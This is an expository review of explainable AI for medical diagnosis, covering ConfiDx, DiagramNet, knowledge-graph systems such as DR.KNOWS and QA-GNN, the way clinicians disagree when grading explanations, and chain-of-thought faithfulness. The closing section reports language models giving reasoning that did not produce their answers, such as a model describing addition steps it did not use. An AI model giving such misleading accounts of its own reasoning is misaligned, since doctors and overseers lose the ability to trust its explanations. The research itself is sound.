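Zhou and colleagues trained four open models of 70 billion parameters on about 17,000 hospital notes for 12 diseases of the heart, liver and hormonal system. They had hidden some of the evidence in half of the notes. The ranges below cover the four models on 4,874 test notes. In the second and third rows, the scores before training are the best model's and the average.

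| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the disease | 20–22% | At least 33% |
| Recognizing that evidence is missing | 6% | 59–66% |
| Identifying the missing evidence | 2% | 21–25% |

The trained models recognized most of the incomplete notes but identified only about a quarter of the missing evidence (last two rows). A warning that something is missing may make a doctor more careful, but the doctor needs to know which test is missing to decide what to do next. Performance also fell on six diseases that the models had not trained on, where they named the disease in 26–29% of cases and identified 14–19% of the missing evidence.

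Zhou and colleagues also compared ConfiDx with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and three other large models on 20 published case reports. They gave each large model the correct diagnosis and its criteria, and asked only whether the report contained enough evidence. The large models answered correctly in 45–65% of cases, and ConfiDx in 80–90%. Newer models have replaced all five, and each case accounts for five percentage points, so the result is weak evidence about the systems a hospital could buy now.

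How Zhou and colleagues produced uncertainty also limits what they can conclude. They removed evidence from notes that met the criteria, and experts then confirmed that the diagnosis still held. Real doubt often has other causes, such as two good tests that disagree or a patient who arrives too early in an illness for the decisive sign to have appeared. The researchers also excluded diseases without clear criteria, where doctors probably need the most help with uncertainty.

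Clinicians then worked with ConfiDx on 200 notes about the six unfamiliar diseases. They diagnosed each patient, the model received their diagnosis, and they saw its response before giving a final answer. Clinicians alone did better than the model alone on every task. With the model's help, they improved by about 11% at recognizing missing evidence and 26% at explaining what was missing, but their diagnoses were barely more accurate.

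The clinicians' first diagnosis was right for 162 patients and wrong for 38. ConfiDx agreed with 148 of the correct diagnoses and 10 of the wrong ones, which Zhou and colleagues take as a sign that it did not simply copy the clinicians. But they still heavily influenced it. Without their input, the models had named the right disease in fewer than 30% of such notes, so most of the 148 agreements probably depended on the clinician's diagnosis. In practice, ConfiDx worked more as a way to check a diagnosis against the guideline than as a way to make one.

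Zhou and colleagues had two physicians grade the model's explanations for a sample of 100 notes on a five-point scale, with a third to settle disagreements. A top score for correctness meant that the model had reproduced more than 80% of the reference explanation. Like the explanation score in DiReCT, this grade measures whether the reasons are medically correct, not whether they produced the diagnosis.

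### Fitting a murmur to each disease

DiagramNet, a heart-sound program that Lim and colleagues designed to explain its diagnoses with diagrams, goes further by making the medical structure part of the calculation. It takes one second of sound from a stethoscope and classifies the heart as normal or as having one of four valve diseases. Each disease has a characteristic murmur, an extra noise between or after the two beats of the "lub-dub". Medical students learn to draw these murmurs as shapes, with height representing loudness.

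| Disease | Shape of the murmur | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis (a stiff aortic valve) | Rises, then falls | Between "lub" and "dub" |
| Mitral regurgitation (a leaking mitral valve) | Flat | Between "lub" and "dub" |
| Mitral valve prolapse (a mitral valve that gives way) | A click, then flat | Between "lub" and "dub" |
| Mitral stenosis (a narrowed mitral valve) | A click, a fade to a low rumble, then a rise | After "dub" |

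The program works in six steps:

1. It finds the part of the recording that contains the murmur.
2. It makes a quick first guess at the diagnosis.
3. For each disease, it drafts the expected shape and adjusts the timing and slopes until the shape fits the recording as closely as possible.
4. It measures how much mismatch remains for each disease.
5. It makes a second diagnosis from the mismatches and the phase of the heartbeat in which the murmur occurs.
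6. It combines the two diagnoses into a final one.

If h(t) is the height of the fitted shape at time t, a(t) is the recorded loudness and n is the number of sound samples in the murmur, the mismatch in step 4 is:

mismatch = Σ [ h(t) − a(t) ]² / n

DiagramNet diagnosed 96.8% of the test recordings correctly, compared with 86.0% for an ordinary neural network. Lim and colleagues trained and tested it on 1,000 recordings, 200 for each of five diagnoses, which they cut into overlapping one-second pieces. In a clinic, the five diagnoses would not be equally common, and many patients would have a disease not on the list or more than one that is.

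The diagram can mislead a doctor about how the program tells mitral stenosis from prolapse. The shape for mitral stenosis has the most adjustable parts, so it can fit a prolapse murmur as well as the prolapse shape does. Lim and colleagues separate the two with a sound medical rule that mitral stenosis produces its murmur after the "dub". But the program bases the timing on its first guess instead of locating the two beats. If that guess was mitral stenosis, it labels the murmur as coming after the "dub", and otherwise as coming before it. A doctor who learns that the program rejected mitral stenosis because of the timing would take the timing as evidence, when the program had inferred it from a diagnosis.

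The final answer also draws directly on the first guess, so the diagram is only part of the calculation. The diagnosis based on the shapes was weaker than the first guess. *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, describes the murmur shapes as faithful. In the modelling study, this meant that the shapes closely matched the murmurs in the recordings, which doesn't establish how much the shapes contributed to the diagnosis.

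Seven fourth- or fifth-year medical students tried the program on a total of 40 cases. For each case, they listened to a recording, gave a diagnosis, and saw the program's answer, followed by either a murmur diagram or one of two heat maps as an explanation. The heat maps highlight the parts of the recording that most affected an ordinary neural network. After seeing the explanation, the students trusted the AI in 12 of 14 cases with a murmur diagram, 5 of 13 with a heat map of pitch and time, and 8 of 13 with a heat map of time alone. Six of the seven found the murmur diagrams most convincing.

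The students' comments help explain the preference but also raise a concern. One student said of the diagrams, "I can understand this without having to think", and admitted that the volume in the waveform would have looked level without the drawing, which made the rise and fall clear. Such a drawing helps when it is right, but the AI had diagnosed every case in the study correctly, so the study didn't test whether a neat diagram of the wrong disease would persuade students. Some also asked for information that the program doesn't use, such as where on the chest the murmur is loudest.

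### From a patient's note to a path in a graph

Someone has to formalize each disease by hand for DiagramNet, and each guideline for DiReCT. A medical knowledge graph promises much wider coverage, because it already contains links between huge numbers of concepts. Most such systems work in four steps:

1. Software maps the words in the patient's note to concepts in the graph.
2. It follows links from those concepts towards diseases and ranks the resulting paths.
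3. It adds the best paths to the language model's prompt, or feeds them to the model in some other form.
4. The clinician sees the diagnosis together with the paths.

For the first step, developers often use the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which the US National Library of Medicine has published since 1990. *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (Zeng, Frisoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that a late 2025 release combines 190 medical vocabularies and contains 3.49 million concepts with more than 17 million names. One of the vocabularies is SNOMED CT, the national standard for health records in the United States. *Integrating UMLS Knowledge into Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering* (2023) gives the example of Addison's disease, a failure of the adrenal glands. Its names include "primary hypoadrenalism" and "enfermedad de Addison", and UMLS gives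 them all the same code. A program can therefore recognize the disease whichever name the doctor used.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*, built DR.KNOWS, which searches the UMLS knowledge graph for possible diagnoses. A physician on the team selected the 107 of UMLS's 270 link types that were most relevant to diagnosis, such as "causative agent of". For a patient with fever, cough and sepsis, the program looks up every concept one link away from these three. It scores each path by how well it fits the patient's note, keeps the best few and follows them one link further, in this case to "pneumonia and influenza" and "respiratory distress syndrome". The program was trained on notes with known diagnoses, where it learned to score paths by comparing those that led to the right disease with those that led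 elsewhere.

Gao and colleagues then asked language models for diagnoses based on intensive care notes, with and without the paths. The scores below combine the percentage of recorded diagnoses that the model identified with the percentage of the model's diagnoses that were in the record. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Without paths | With paths |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on the task | 26.2 | 27.8 |
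| Clinical-T5, trained on the task | 19.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples in the prompt | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5, five examples in the prompt | 21.0 | 26.0 |

The paths helped every model, but none of the scores is high, and all of these models are now several generations old. A stronger model has already learned much of what UMLS contains, so it may gain less from it. Two medical professionals read GPT-3.5's reasoning for 92 notes and judged it correct in 55% of cases with the paths and 50% without. The answers with paths left out diagnoses more often (16% of cases versus 10%), though that difference could be due to chance.

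### Where the links go wrong

Errors can begin at the first step, when a program matches words to concepts. In UMLS, the word "cold" can mean a low temperature, a common infection or chronic obstructive lung disease, and a program that picks the wrong meaning for a breathless patient will follow accurate links from the wrong concept. Zeng and colleagues checked 219 concepts that two widely used programs had assigned to the answer options of ten exam questions. Only 47% of one program's choices and 36% of the other's were correct, and the rest were wrong or too general to be useful. The sample is small, and short answer options give a program less context than a patient's note does.

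Notes are also difficult to interpret because doctors record what a patient doesn't have as well as what they do. In one of Gao and colleagues' cases, the doctor wrote "no known drug allergies". DR.KNOWS extracted the concept "drug allergy" and followed it to an allergy to a particular antihistamine. A clinician who saw the path next to the note would catch the error immediately, which is a good argument for displaying the path. But the language model received the path as knowledge about the patient's case.

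Links can also be missing, sometimes because developers removed them. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that used UMLS and found that none had used all of it. Three well-known systems kept only two of its vocabularies, one for drugs and one for diseases. This reduced the number of recognizable concepts in a typical exam question from about 68 to one. Restricting the graph keeps the computation manageable, since the number of reachable concepts grows very quickly with each extra link, but a graph that leaves out a patient's main symptom can't help explain it.

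Medical knowledge changes, so links in a knowledge graph go out of date. The National Library of Medicine updates UMLS twice a year, yet 84% of the reviewed studies did not report which release they used. The most popular program for recognizing concepts still uses a release from 2020 by default. Clinicians viewing a path should be able to see when someone last checked each link, just as they can see the date on a guideline.

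Even a current and accurate link may not record a cause. UMLS keeps each link's original meaning, one of more than a thousand, but also sorts all links into 13 broad categories, one of which amounts to "related to". Suppose a graph connects warfarin, a drug that hinders clotting, with pulmonary embolism because doctors treat embolism with warfarin. A program that ignored the type of link might count a warfarin prescription as evidence that a breathless patient has a new clot, although the drug makes one less likely. A path through such a link may look relevant, but it isn't an explanation in the causal sense described in earlier sections.

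Rare diseases are especially hard to rank. A bare link between a disease and fever doesn't include how often the disease causes fever or how common the disease is, the two numbers needed to apply Bayes' theorem. Influenza and a disease with 50 known patients can therefore look equally well supported. A program like DR.KNOWS can learn from past patients which paths to prefer, but its training set of about a thousand notes will include few rare diseases, so it may learn to ignore them. Some specialist resources, such as the Human Phenotype Ontology, record how often many rare diseases produce each finding. A developer could use those frequencies in the ranking, which would improve it more than adding links would.

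DR.KNOWS also had trouble with ordinary diseases. Its most accurate version found 37% of the recorded diagnoses, and about four in five of the concepts it returned were not among them. These figures count only diagnoses the program could have reached in two links, so they slightly overstate its performance.

### Whether the path led to the answer

Even if every link in a path is correct, current and causal, the language model may have reached its diagnosis without using the path. Gao and colleagues describe a patient with cirrhosis for whom DR.KNOWS supplied a path to that disease, but GPT-3.5 left cirrhosis out of its answer. If a model can ignore a correct path, it can also reach a correct answer for other reasons when the path it was given leads to the same answer.

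Zeng and colleagues found a case of this in QA-GNN, a system that answers medical exam questions by combining a language model with a graph. Its software failed to recognize any concept in 59% of the answer options. The code inserted ethanol as a placeholder for a missing answer concept and the amino acid serine for a missing question concept. Zeng and colleagues discovered the placeholders by reading the code. The published papers on this and similar systems don't mention them.

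When retrained with six versions of the graph, QA-GNN had an accuracy of 37.5–38.7%. When retrained with a graph containing only placeholders, it scored 37.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. On this evidence, a path shown from the question to QA-GNN's answer usually hadn't helped the system reach that answer, though a reader would naturally assume it had. A related system, GreaseLM, seems to have made some use of its graphs, since it scored 37.7–39.3% with real graphs and 36.7% without.

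Zeng and colleagues also gave graph evidence to ten newer open models and counted how many of their earlier mistakes the models corrected. In a small trial with step-by-step reasoning, the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 corrected 18% of its mistakes when given the neighbouring concepts and their links, and 47% when given paths from question to answer with a definition of each concept. Other models did best with the bare links. These results are more encouraging than QA-GNN's, but they leave out the questions that the models had originally answered correctly, and the added evidence may have led the models to get some of those wrong.

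Paths are also easy to find, so they are weak evidence that a model's answer is right. In the full UMLS, connecting the concepts in a typical exam question and its answer options by paths of up to two links produces a network of about 47,000 concepts. Many wrong answers will have a plausible path too. A program that looked for paths only after the model had answered could therefore produce a well-sourced argument for whatever answer the model gave.

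A good structure lets a doctor trace each claim. "Surgery nine days ago" leads back to a line in the woman's record, and "surgery raises the risk of a clot" leads to a guideline or a knowledge graph link with a source. The doctor can find a false claim, correct it and judge whether the remaining claims still support a diagnosis of embolism, without knowing how the model works. But the doctor can't tell whether the model would have changed its answer after the same correction.

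How much a structure reveals about the reasoning behind a diagnosis depends on how closely it controls the output. In the Wells score for pulmonary embolism, the calculation is the explanation, and anyone can change an answer, such as whether the calf is tender, and recalculate. In Graph of States, the structure has partial control, since fixed rules use the causal graph to decide which hypothesis to pursue next. But when a language model writes out the Wells score beside its diagnosis, the score may have no effect on the diagnosis. All seven items may be correct and the total may be above 4, yet the model may have answered "pulmonary embolism" because the note came from an orthopaedic ward.

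## Why clinicians disagree about the quality of an explanation

Two doctors can accept every claim in an explanation and still disagree about whether the explanation is good. Researchers who study diagnostic models often ask physicians to grade the models' explanations, and the grades depend heavily on who gives them. Part of the variation occurs because physicians sometimes overlook things. They also apply different standards, and the same explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

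### Six standards

The two main candidate explanations for the patient's pleuritic pain, swollen leg and high fever were embolism alone and pneumonia with cellulitis. The percentages below come from the same invented figures as before.

| Standard | Embolism alone | Pneumonia with cellulitis |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the findings | All three, but high fever only rarely | All three |
| Simplicity | One disease | Two diseases |
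| Probability | 16% | 54% |
| Causal mechanism | One clot that moved from leg to lung | Two separate infections |
| Coherence with known medicine | High fever is unusual | Each finding is typical of one of the infections |
| Usefulness for the next decision | Points to a scan | Points to antibiotics |

In *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), Peter Lipton distinguished the likeliest explanation, the one most probably true, from the "loveliest", the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. The two can differ. For example, "Opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power" is almost certainly true but provides no understanding.

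For this patient, embolism ties the findings together better because a single event accounts for both the leg and chest findings, but pneumonia with cellulitis is more likely. A doctor who grades explanations by how well they tie the findings together will prefer embolism, while a colleague who grades them by probability will prefer the two infections, even if both agree on every entry in the table.

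Lipton thought that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, and he discussed the objection that loveliness varies from person to person. Part of his answer was that people with different interests often ask different questions. One doctor may want to know why the pain and swelling occurred together, and another why the fever is so high. An embolism explains the first well and the second badly, so the doctors' verdicts on it need not conflict. They do conflict if a researcher asks each doctor for a single grade.

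Van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection, that the best available explanation may be false because the true one is not among those considered, also applies to clinicians who grade explanations. Lupus, an autoimmune disease, can inflame the lining of the lungs, cause fever and promote clots in the leg. If a patient has lupus but neither explanation mentions it, two doctors may agree completely about which explanation is better without considering the actual disease.

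### How much clinicians disagree

Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. If two doctors each approve 90% of explanations at random, they will give the same verdict 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, agreement is "moderate" from about 0.4.

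An early study found little agreement among doctors about which explanations contained errors. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) gave three experienced doctors 500 explanations, written by GPT-3.5, of why a patient's complaints fitted the diagnosis in the patient's record. In the 388 cases where all three doctors accepted the diagnosis, at least one found an error in 115 explanations (30%), but two or more objected to the same explanation in only 20 (5%).

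Umerenkov and colleagues don't report a kappa, but their counts give one of about 0.08. Any two of the doctors gave the same verdict about 81% of the time, compared with the 79% expected by chance. Kappa tends to be low when one verdict is rare, as it was here. Still, if the doctors had objected at random, each at their own rate, their objections would have overlapped on about 14 explanations, not far below the 20 observed.

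The doctors also disagreed about what counts as an explanation. One said that 45 of the 388 texts did not explain the diagnosis at all, another said this about one text, and the third said it about none.

Some of the disagreement came from oversight. Umerenkov and colleagues found that when only one doctor objected to an explanation, the objection was often a valid concern that the other two had missed. A researcher on the team with medical training rechecked 40 explanations that at least two doctors had faulted and found invented symptoms in 24 of them, but the doctors had mentioned invented symptoms in only 12. Anyone can check for invented symptoms by reading the patient's complaints, so the doctors had overlooked them rather than applied a different standard.

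Individual doctors were not fully consistent either. When they saw 131 of the pairs of complaints and diagnoses again more than a month later, they repeated their verdict on the diagnosis in 93–98% of cases, but their verdict on whether the explanation contained errors in only 72–92%. GPT-3.5 had written new explanations by then, so some of the changed verdicts about errors were probably correct.

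In the preprint *Interpretable Differential Diagnosis with Dual-Inference Large Language Models* (2024), Zhou and colleagues had two physicians grade Dual-Inf's explanations for 100 notes, from 1 to 5, on correctness, completeness and usefulness. A third physician settled any differences, so the published grades don't show how often the first two disagreed. The preprint does report agreement on a different task, writing the reference answers. The Jaccard score, which is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one, was 0.885 for the diagnoses and 0.859 for the supporting reasons.

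This agreement is far better than Umerenkov and colleagues found, perhaps because of the task. For each disease, the physicians had to pick out the supporting findings in a short exercise, which medical students practise for exams. Doctors may agree quite well about which findings support pneumonia but still disagree about whether a paragraph on pneumonia is good.

### Which type of explanation clinicians prefer

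Clinicians disagree about the form of an explanation as well as its content. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, studied ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five from emergency medicine and five from infectious diseases. The researchers had models that predicted whether a patient with COVID-19 needed to stay in hospital. For each patient, the clinicians saw three explanations:

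- a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the model's variables affect one another's probabilities
- SHAP scores for the patient's features
- a small decision tree from a program called AraucanaXAI

Bergomi and colleagues paired clinicians by years of experience and had both members of each pair rate explanations for the same ten patients. The clinicians rated each explanation from 1 to 6 on how easy it was to understand and how much it helped them decide. The researchers measured agreement within each pair using weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. No pair reached 0.4 for any of the three methods.

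Each pair contained one clinician from each specialty, so the low kappas could reflect differences between individuals or between departments. The clinicians' preferences suggest that departments matter. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable method in 72% of their ratings, compared with 44% for emergency doctors, who chose the decision tree in 36%. An emergency doctor who talked through the ratings liked the trees because they resembled the mental flowcharts used in emergency medicine. But with five clinicians in each group, one person's taste could shift these percentages substantially.

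In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 39 nurses and physicians from two American health systems. Their model predicted whether a patient on an ordinary ward would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. The clinicians reviewed five high-risk patients, each with three explanations. An attribution gave each measurement a score, a counterfactual showed which changes would have lowered the predicted risk, and a rule listed conditions that were enough for the prediction. The averages below are on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

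| Statement about the explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It improved my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Attribution ranked first on every statement, but by at most a quarter of a point, while individual ratings typically differed from the average by about a full point. When the clinicians rated each type again at the end, these differences were no longer statistically significant. Brown and colleagues recommend attribution as the main type of explanation, supplemented by others. Their results also support letting clinicians choose, since 46% wanted to see several types together.

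Clinicians may have chosen the best of a bad lot here too, since attribution, their favourite of the three types, had an average trust rating between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". A preference also doesn't show that an explanation is accurate. SHAP was the favourite in the Pavia study, but Huang and Marques-Silva proved that Shapley values can assign importance to a feature that has no effect on the output. In Brown and colleagues' study, 77% of clinicians wanted to see only the few most important features, but a formal abductive explanation can't always be that short.

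### Why there is no answer key

Graders disagree even about diagnoses, which they can compare with a published answer. In the test of Graph of States, the human judge's share of exact matches for the system was eight percentage points higher than the model judge's. Luo and colleagues attribute the gap to the model judge, which they think relied on similar wording and missed different expressions for the same disease. The two judges' totals differed by less than four percentage points for each of the other eight methods, so the choice of judge mattered most for the researchers' own system. They used only one human judge, so the test does not show how much two clinicians would have differed.

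Even the reference answer for an explanation is open to dispute. One of the Dual-Inf exercises describes a 25-year-old man who drove into a tree. He has large bruises on the left of his chest, tender ribs, and pain that gets worse when he moves or breathes in. The physicians' reference list contains a collapsed lung, blood around the lung and pneumonia, but not a broken rib, which many doctors would want on the list. Dual-Inf and both methods shown beside it put a broken rib first, with the bruises and tender ribs as reasons, and received no credit for it.

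Experts can also reach the same diagnosis in different ways. One doctor might suspect an embolism after adding up the Wells score, another because the patient resembles someone she treated last month, and a third after ruling out everything else that seemed likely. If a researcher graded explanations against one doctor's reasons, the other two would lose marks even though they reached the correct diagnosis sensibly.

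Doctors may not be able to state their reasons fully. Kuo, Freethy and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, reviewed 44 interview and focus group studies. A researcher in one of them described clinicians as "black boxes too", because they can hardly explain their own diagnoses. Some clinicians agreed, and one said that they "work in a complete black box" and that nobody questions them. Another described getting a gut feeling that a patient is very ill just from looking at the person.

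A doctor's written reasons are partly a reconstruction of the doctor's thinking. When Wang and colleagues scored models against physicians' explanations in DiReCT, they could use only the reasoning that the physicians had managed to put into words. Kuo and colleagues found that many people judge an AI tool's credibility by whether it agrees with clinicians. A grader who does this would mark down a sound explanation because it led to a diagnosis the grader disagreed with.

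The problem is harder in mental health care. *Toward an epistemic grounding of clinical reasoning* argues that a psychological diagnosis rests on two acts of interpretation. The patient puts an inner experience into words, and the clinician works out what those words mean for this patient. The clinician also learns from their own emotional responses during the conversation, and much of what they learn is hard to put into words. A language model that reads only the transcript would lack this information, as would a second clinician who grades the explanation from the transcript alone.

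The paper also holds that a list of symptoms that meets the official criteria for a disorder does not by itself explain the patient's suffering. A good explanation would show how the symptoms arose in this person's life and what keeps them going. A psychiatrist who accepts this view will give a low grade to an explanation that a colleague using the criteria considers complete.

This argument is philosophical, and the paper concedes that an emotional response can mislead a clinician as well as inform one. It also mentions that clinical supervisors often help to explain a patient's difficulties without ever meeting the patient, which is awkward for its view. It accepts that the argument would be weaker if controlled studies found that AI systems could produce and revise equally good explanations from the recorded information alone.

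Even clinicians who agree about the patient may need different things from an explanation. Physicians in Brown and colleagues' study considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' views did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often, so an explanation is less likely to change what they do next. A nurse who rates an explanation as not useful may be accurately reporting that it did not help with nursing work.

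### Attempts to make grading less subjective

One remedy is to grade the parts of an explanation separately. The Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA) scale, originally designed to assess trainee doctors' notes, gives up to four points for the summary of the case, and up to two each for the differential diagnosis, the explanation of the leading diagnosis and the discussion of alternatives. When three raters scored the same trainees' notes, their intraclass correlation was 0.84. This statistic approaches 1 when nearly all the variation in scores comes from the notes rather than the raters.

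Physicians also agree well when they use R-IDEA to score language models' answers, but the scale may be too easy for the models. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), two physicians agreed on 79 of 80 scores, with a kappa of 0.89. Senior physicians received full marks on 28 of 80 answers, while OpenAI's o1-preview received full marks on 78 of 80, so the scale can't show which of those 78 explanations are better than others.

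High marks don't guarantee a correct diagnosis either, because a model can summarize the case neatly and discuss the alternatives while favouring the wrong disease. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) applied an adapted version of R-IDEA to 17 models, which averaged 8.2 out of 10. The correlation between their scores and their accuracy was 0.56, so differences in reasoning scores accounted for about a third of the differences in accuracy. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 8.9 for reasoning but was right in only 56% of cases, below the median.

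Other rubrics use more specific items. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomized trial, three graders scored physicians' answers with a rubric that covered the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the next step. The graders' agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.66. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely scores on a rubric's items vary together, was 0.64, and it rose slightly when the researchers left out the final diagnosis. Researchers usually aim for an alpha above 0.7, so this result suggests that the rubric's parts measured somewhat different abilities. A single total can therefore hide what a physician did well.

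Graders agree more easily on yes/no items. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four language models score 122 of medical students' case summaries that two experts had already scored. The models matched the experts more often on yes/no items, such as whether the facts were accurate, than on three-point items, such as how well the student had narrowed down the possible diagnoses.

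Their results also show that a consistent grader may not be correct. Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost identical scores when it repeated the task five times, but with the best prompt it matched the experts on only 71% of items. The experts' own scores were negotiated, since the two had practised on 25 summaries together and discussed every later difference until they agreed.

Raters are often trained to apply the same criteria before they score, which makes reliability figures hard to interpret. *Empirical comparison of three assessment instruments of clinical reasoning capability* reports intraclass correlations from 0.77 to 0.98 for three rubrics, after the raters had compared their criteria on batches of notes until they agreed. The figures show that people can learn to apply the same criteria, but doctors who had not attended the training might reject those criteria.

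Panels reduce the influence of any one grader. If r is the reliability of a single grader's score, the reliability of the average of k graders is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If a single grader's reliability (r) is 0.4, the average of three graders' scores would have a reliability of 0.67, and the average of six would have 0.8. *Validity, reliability and feasibility of a new observation rating tool* (Haring, Klaarwater and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why averaging is needed. Six raters watched the same 15 encounters between students and patients. The items on the rating form were highly consistent with one another (an alpha of 0.87), yet agreement between single raters was poor. Averaging offsets one rater's occasional lapses, but it doesn't remove a preference that the whole panel shares, such as one that six emergency doctors might have for decision trees.

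Graders can also compare two explanations and choose the better one, so they don't have to decide what a score of "4" means. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* cites a trial in which three heart specialists compared assessments without knowing who had written them. They preferred assessments that cardiologists had produced with help from AMIE, a diagnostic AI system, in 46.7% of comparisons, and those by cardiologists alone in 32.7%. They preferred neither in about a fifth.

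Pairwise choices can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three doctors compare three explanations for the patient with the fever: embolism alone, pneumonia with cellulitis, and embolism with cellulitis.

| Doctor's main standard | Ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity, then probability | Embolism alone | Pneumonia with cellulitis | Embolism with cellulitis |
| Probability | Pneumonia with cellulitis | Embolism with cellulitis | Embolism alone |
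| Not missing a treatable disease | Embolism with cellulitis | Embolism alone | Pneumonia with cellulitis |

Two of the three doctors prefer embolism alone to pneumonia with cellulitis, two prefer pneumonia with cellulitis to embolism with cellulitis, and two prefer embolism with cellulitis to embolism alone. Each explanation loses to another by two votes to one, so the panel has no favourite, even though each doctor's ranking is consistent. More careful grading would not help, because none of the doctors has made a mistake.

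### Facts and value judgements

Many disputes about an explanation are about facts. A grader can check the record to see whether the patient had a fever, and whether the explanation left out a finding that counts against its diagnosis. Medical research can show how often embolism causes a high fever. The probability of each hypothesis is harder to establish, but it is also a factual question, and doctors who disagree about it can look for better data.

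Disagreement about simplicity is also partly factual. The prior probabilities already account for any tendency of simpler explanations to be true. But simplicity also makes an explanation easier to read, and readers differ in how much of it they want. A busy nurse and a specialist preparing for a case conference can reasonably want explanations of different lengths.

The usefulness of an explanation depends on values even when the facts are clear. If p is the probability of an embolism, and a doctor considers a missed embolism r times as bad as an unnecessary scan, then scanning is better when p × r > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + r). A doctor who sets r at 50 would scan any patient whose risk is above about 2%, while one who sets it at 10 would scan only above about 9%.

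Two doctors may grade the same explanation differently because they order scans at different levels of risk. If a patient has a 5% risk of embolism, an explanation that mentions embolism only as an unlikely alternative would satisfy a doctor who scans only at higher risks. A doctor who would scan at 5% would call it dangerous, because it might persuade someone to skip the scan. Research can measure how often scans and missed clots cause harm, but it can't settle how to weigh a small chance of death against the radiation, cost and worry of a scan for everyone else. If a hospital averaged the two grades, it would hide the doctors' disagreement about when to scan.

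## Whether a written explanation reflects how the model reached its answer

Doctors could agree on what makes a good explanation and still not know whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Suppose two language models are given the record of the woman with the swollen calf and write the same paragraph, which cites her recent surgery, sudden breathlessness and swollen calf as reasons for diagnosing a pulmonary embolism. The first model would have answered "pneumonia" if her calf had been normal, but the second answers "pulmonary embolism" for almost every breathless patient on an orthopaedic ward. A fair rater would grade both explanations the same, but the second is unfaithful because it cites the swollen calf when the model would probably have given the same answer without it.

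*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of grading schemes, notes that checklists verify the content of a model's output, not why the model produced it. To find out why, researchers have to change the input or the reasoning and see what happens to the answer.

### How an answer can bypass the stated reasons

A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. If the model writes out its reasoning first, which researchers call a chain of thought, that reasoning becomes part of the input for the answer and can influence it. But the input still includes the patient's note. *CASE* (2026) treats the question, the reasoning and the answer as three variables. In a faithful chain of thought, the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. A model can also take a shortcut from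 the question to the answer and produce reasoning that doesn't affect the answer. If it gives the diagnosis before the reasons, the reasons can't have influenced the diagnosis, although they may still describe its causes correctly.

Researchers at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59, and found that its explanation did not match its calculation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model combined a stored pattern for adding numbers of roughly that size with a more exact calculation. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

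Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought:

- **Causal relevance:** each step matters to the answer. If the model would give the same answer after "her calf is swollen" became "her calf is normal", that step was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer results from the reasoning and not from something else, such as a hint in the prompt.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning includes every factor that was critical to the answer, though not every internal calculation.
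- **Soundness:** the reasoning is correct by the standards of the field.

Soundness is an odd part of this definition, because a model that reasons badly is still faithful if it reports that reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness isn't a strict requirement. It is also the part of the definition that a medical rater can best judge from the text.

### What raters can find in the text

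The best-known medical study of right answers with wrong reasons assessed whether the reasoning was sound. In *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*, Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether patients at an Indian hospital had rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. The best model was right about 95% of the time, but specialists judged nearly 68% of the reasoning to be incorrect.

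Both figures should be read with caution. About 85% of the 160 patients in the dataset had the disease, so a program that diagnosed it in everyone would have been right about 85% of the time. The specialists assessed the reasoning for only ten patients, five with the disease and five without. In one set-up, Gemini 2.0 Flash diagnosed nine of the ten correctly and gave fully correct reasons for one.

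The study can't show that the reasons were unfaithful. The prompt in its appendix supplies the diagnosis and then asks the model for reasons. If the researchers used this prompt throughout, the model was justifying a diagnosis it had been given. Some of the reasons were poor. For a 45-year-old woman, Gemini listed pain that got worse with activity and better with rest as support for rheumatoid arthritis, although the same prompt had instructed it to look for the opposite pattern.

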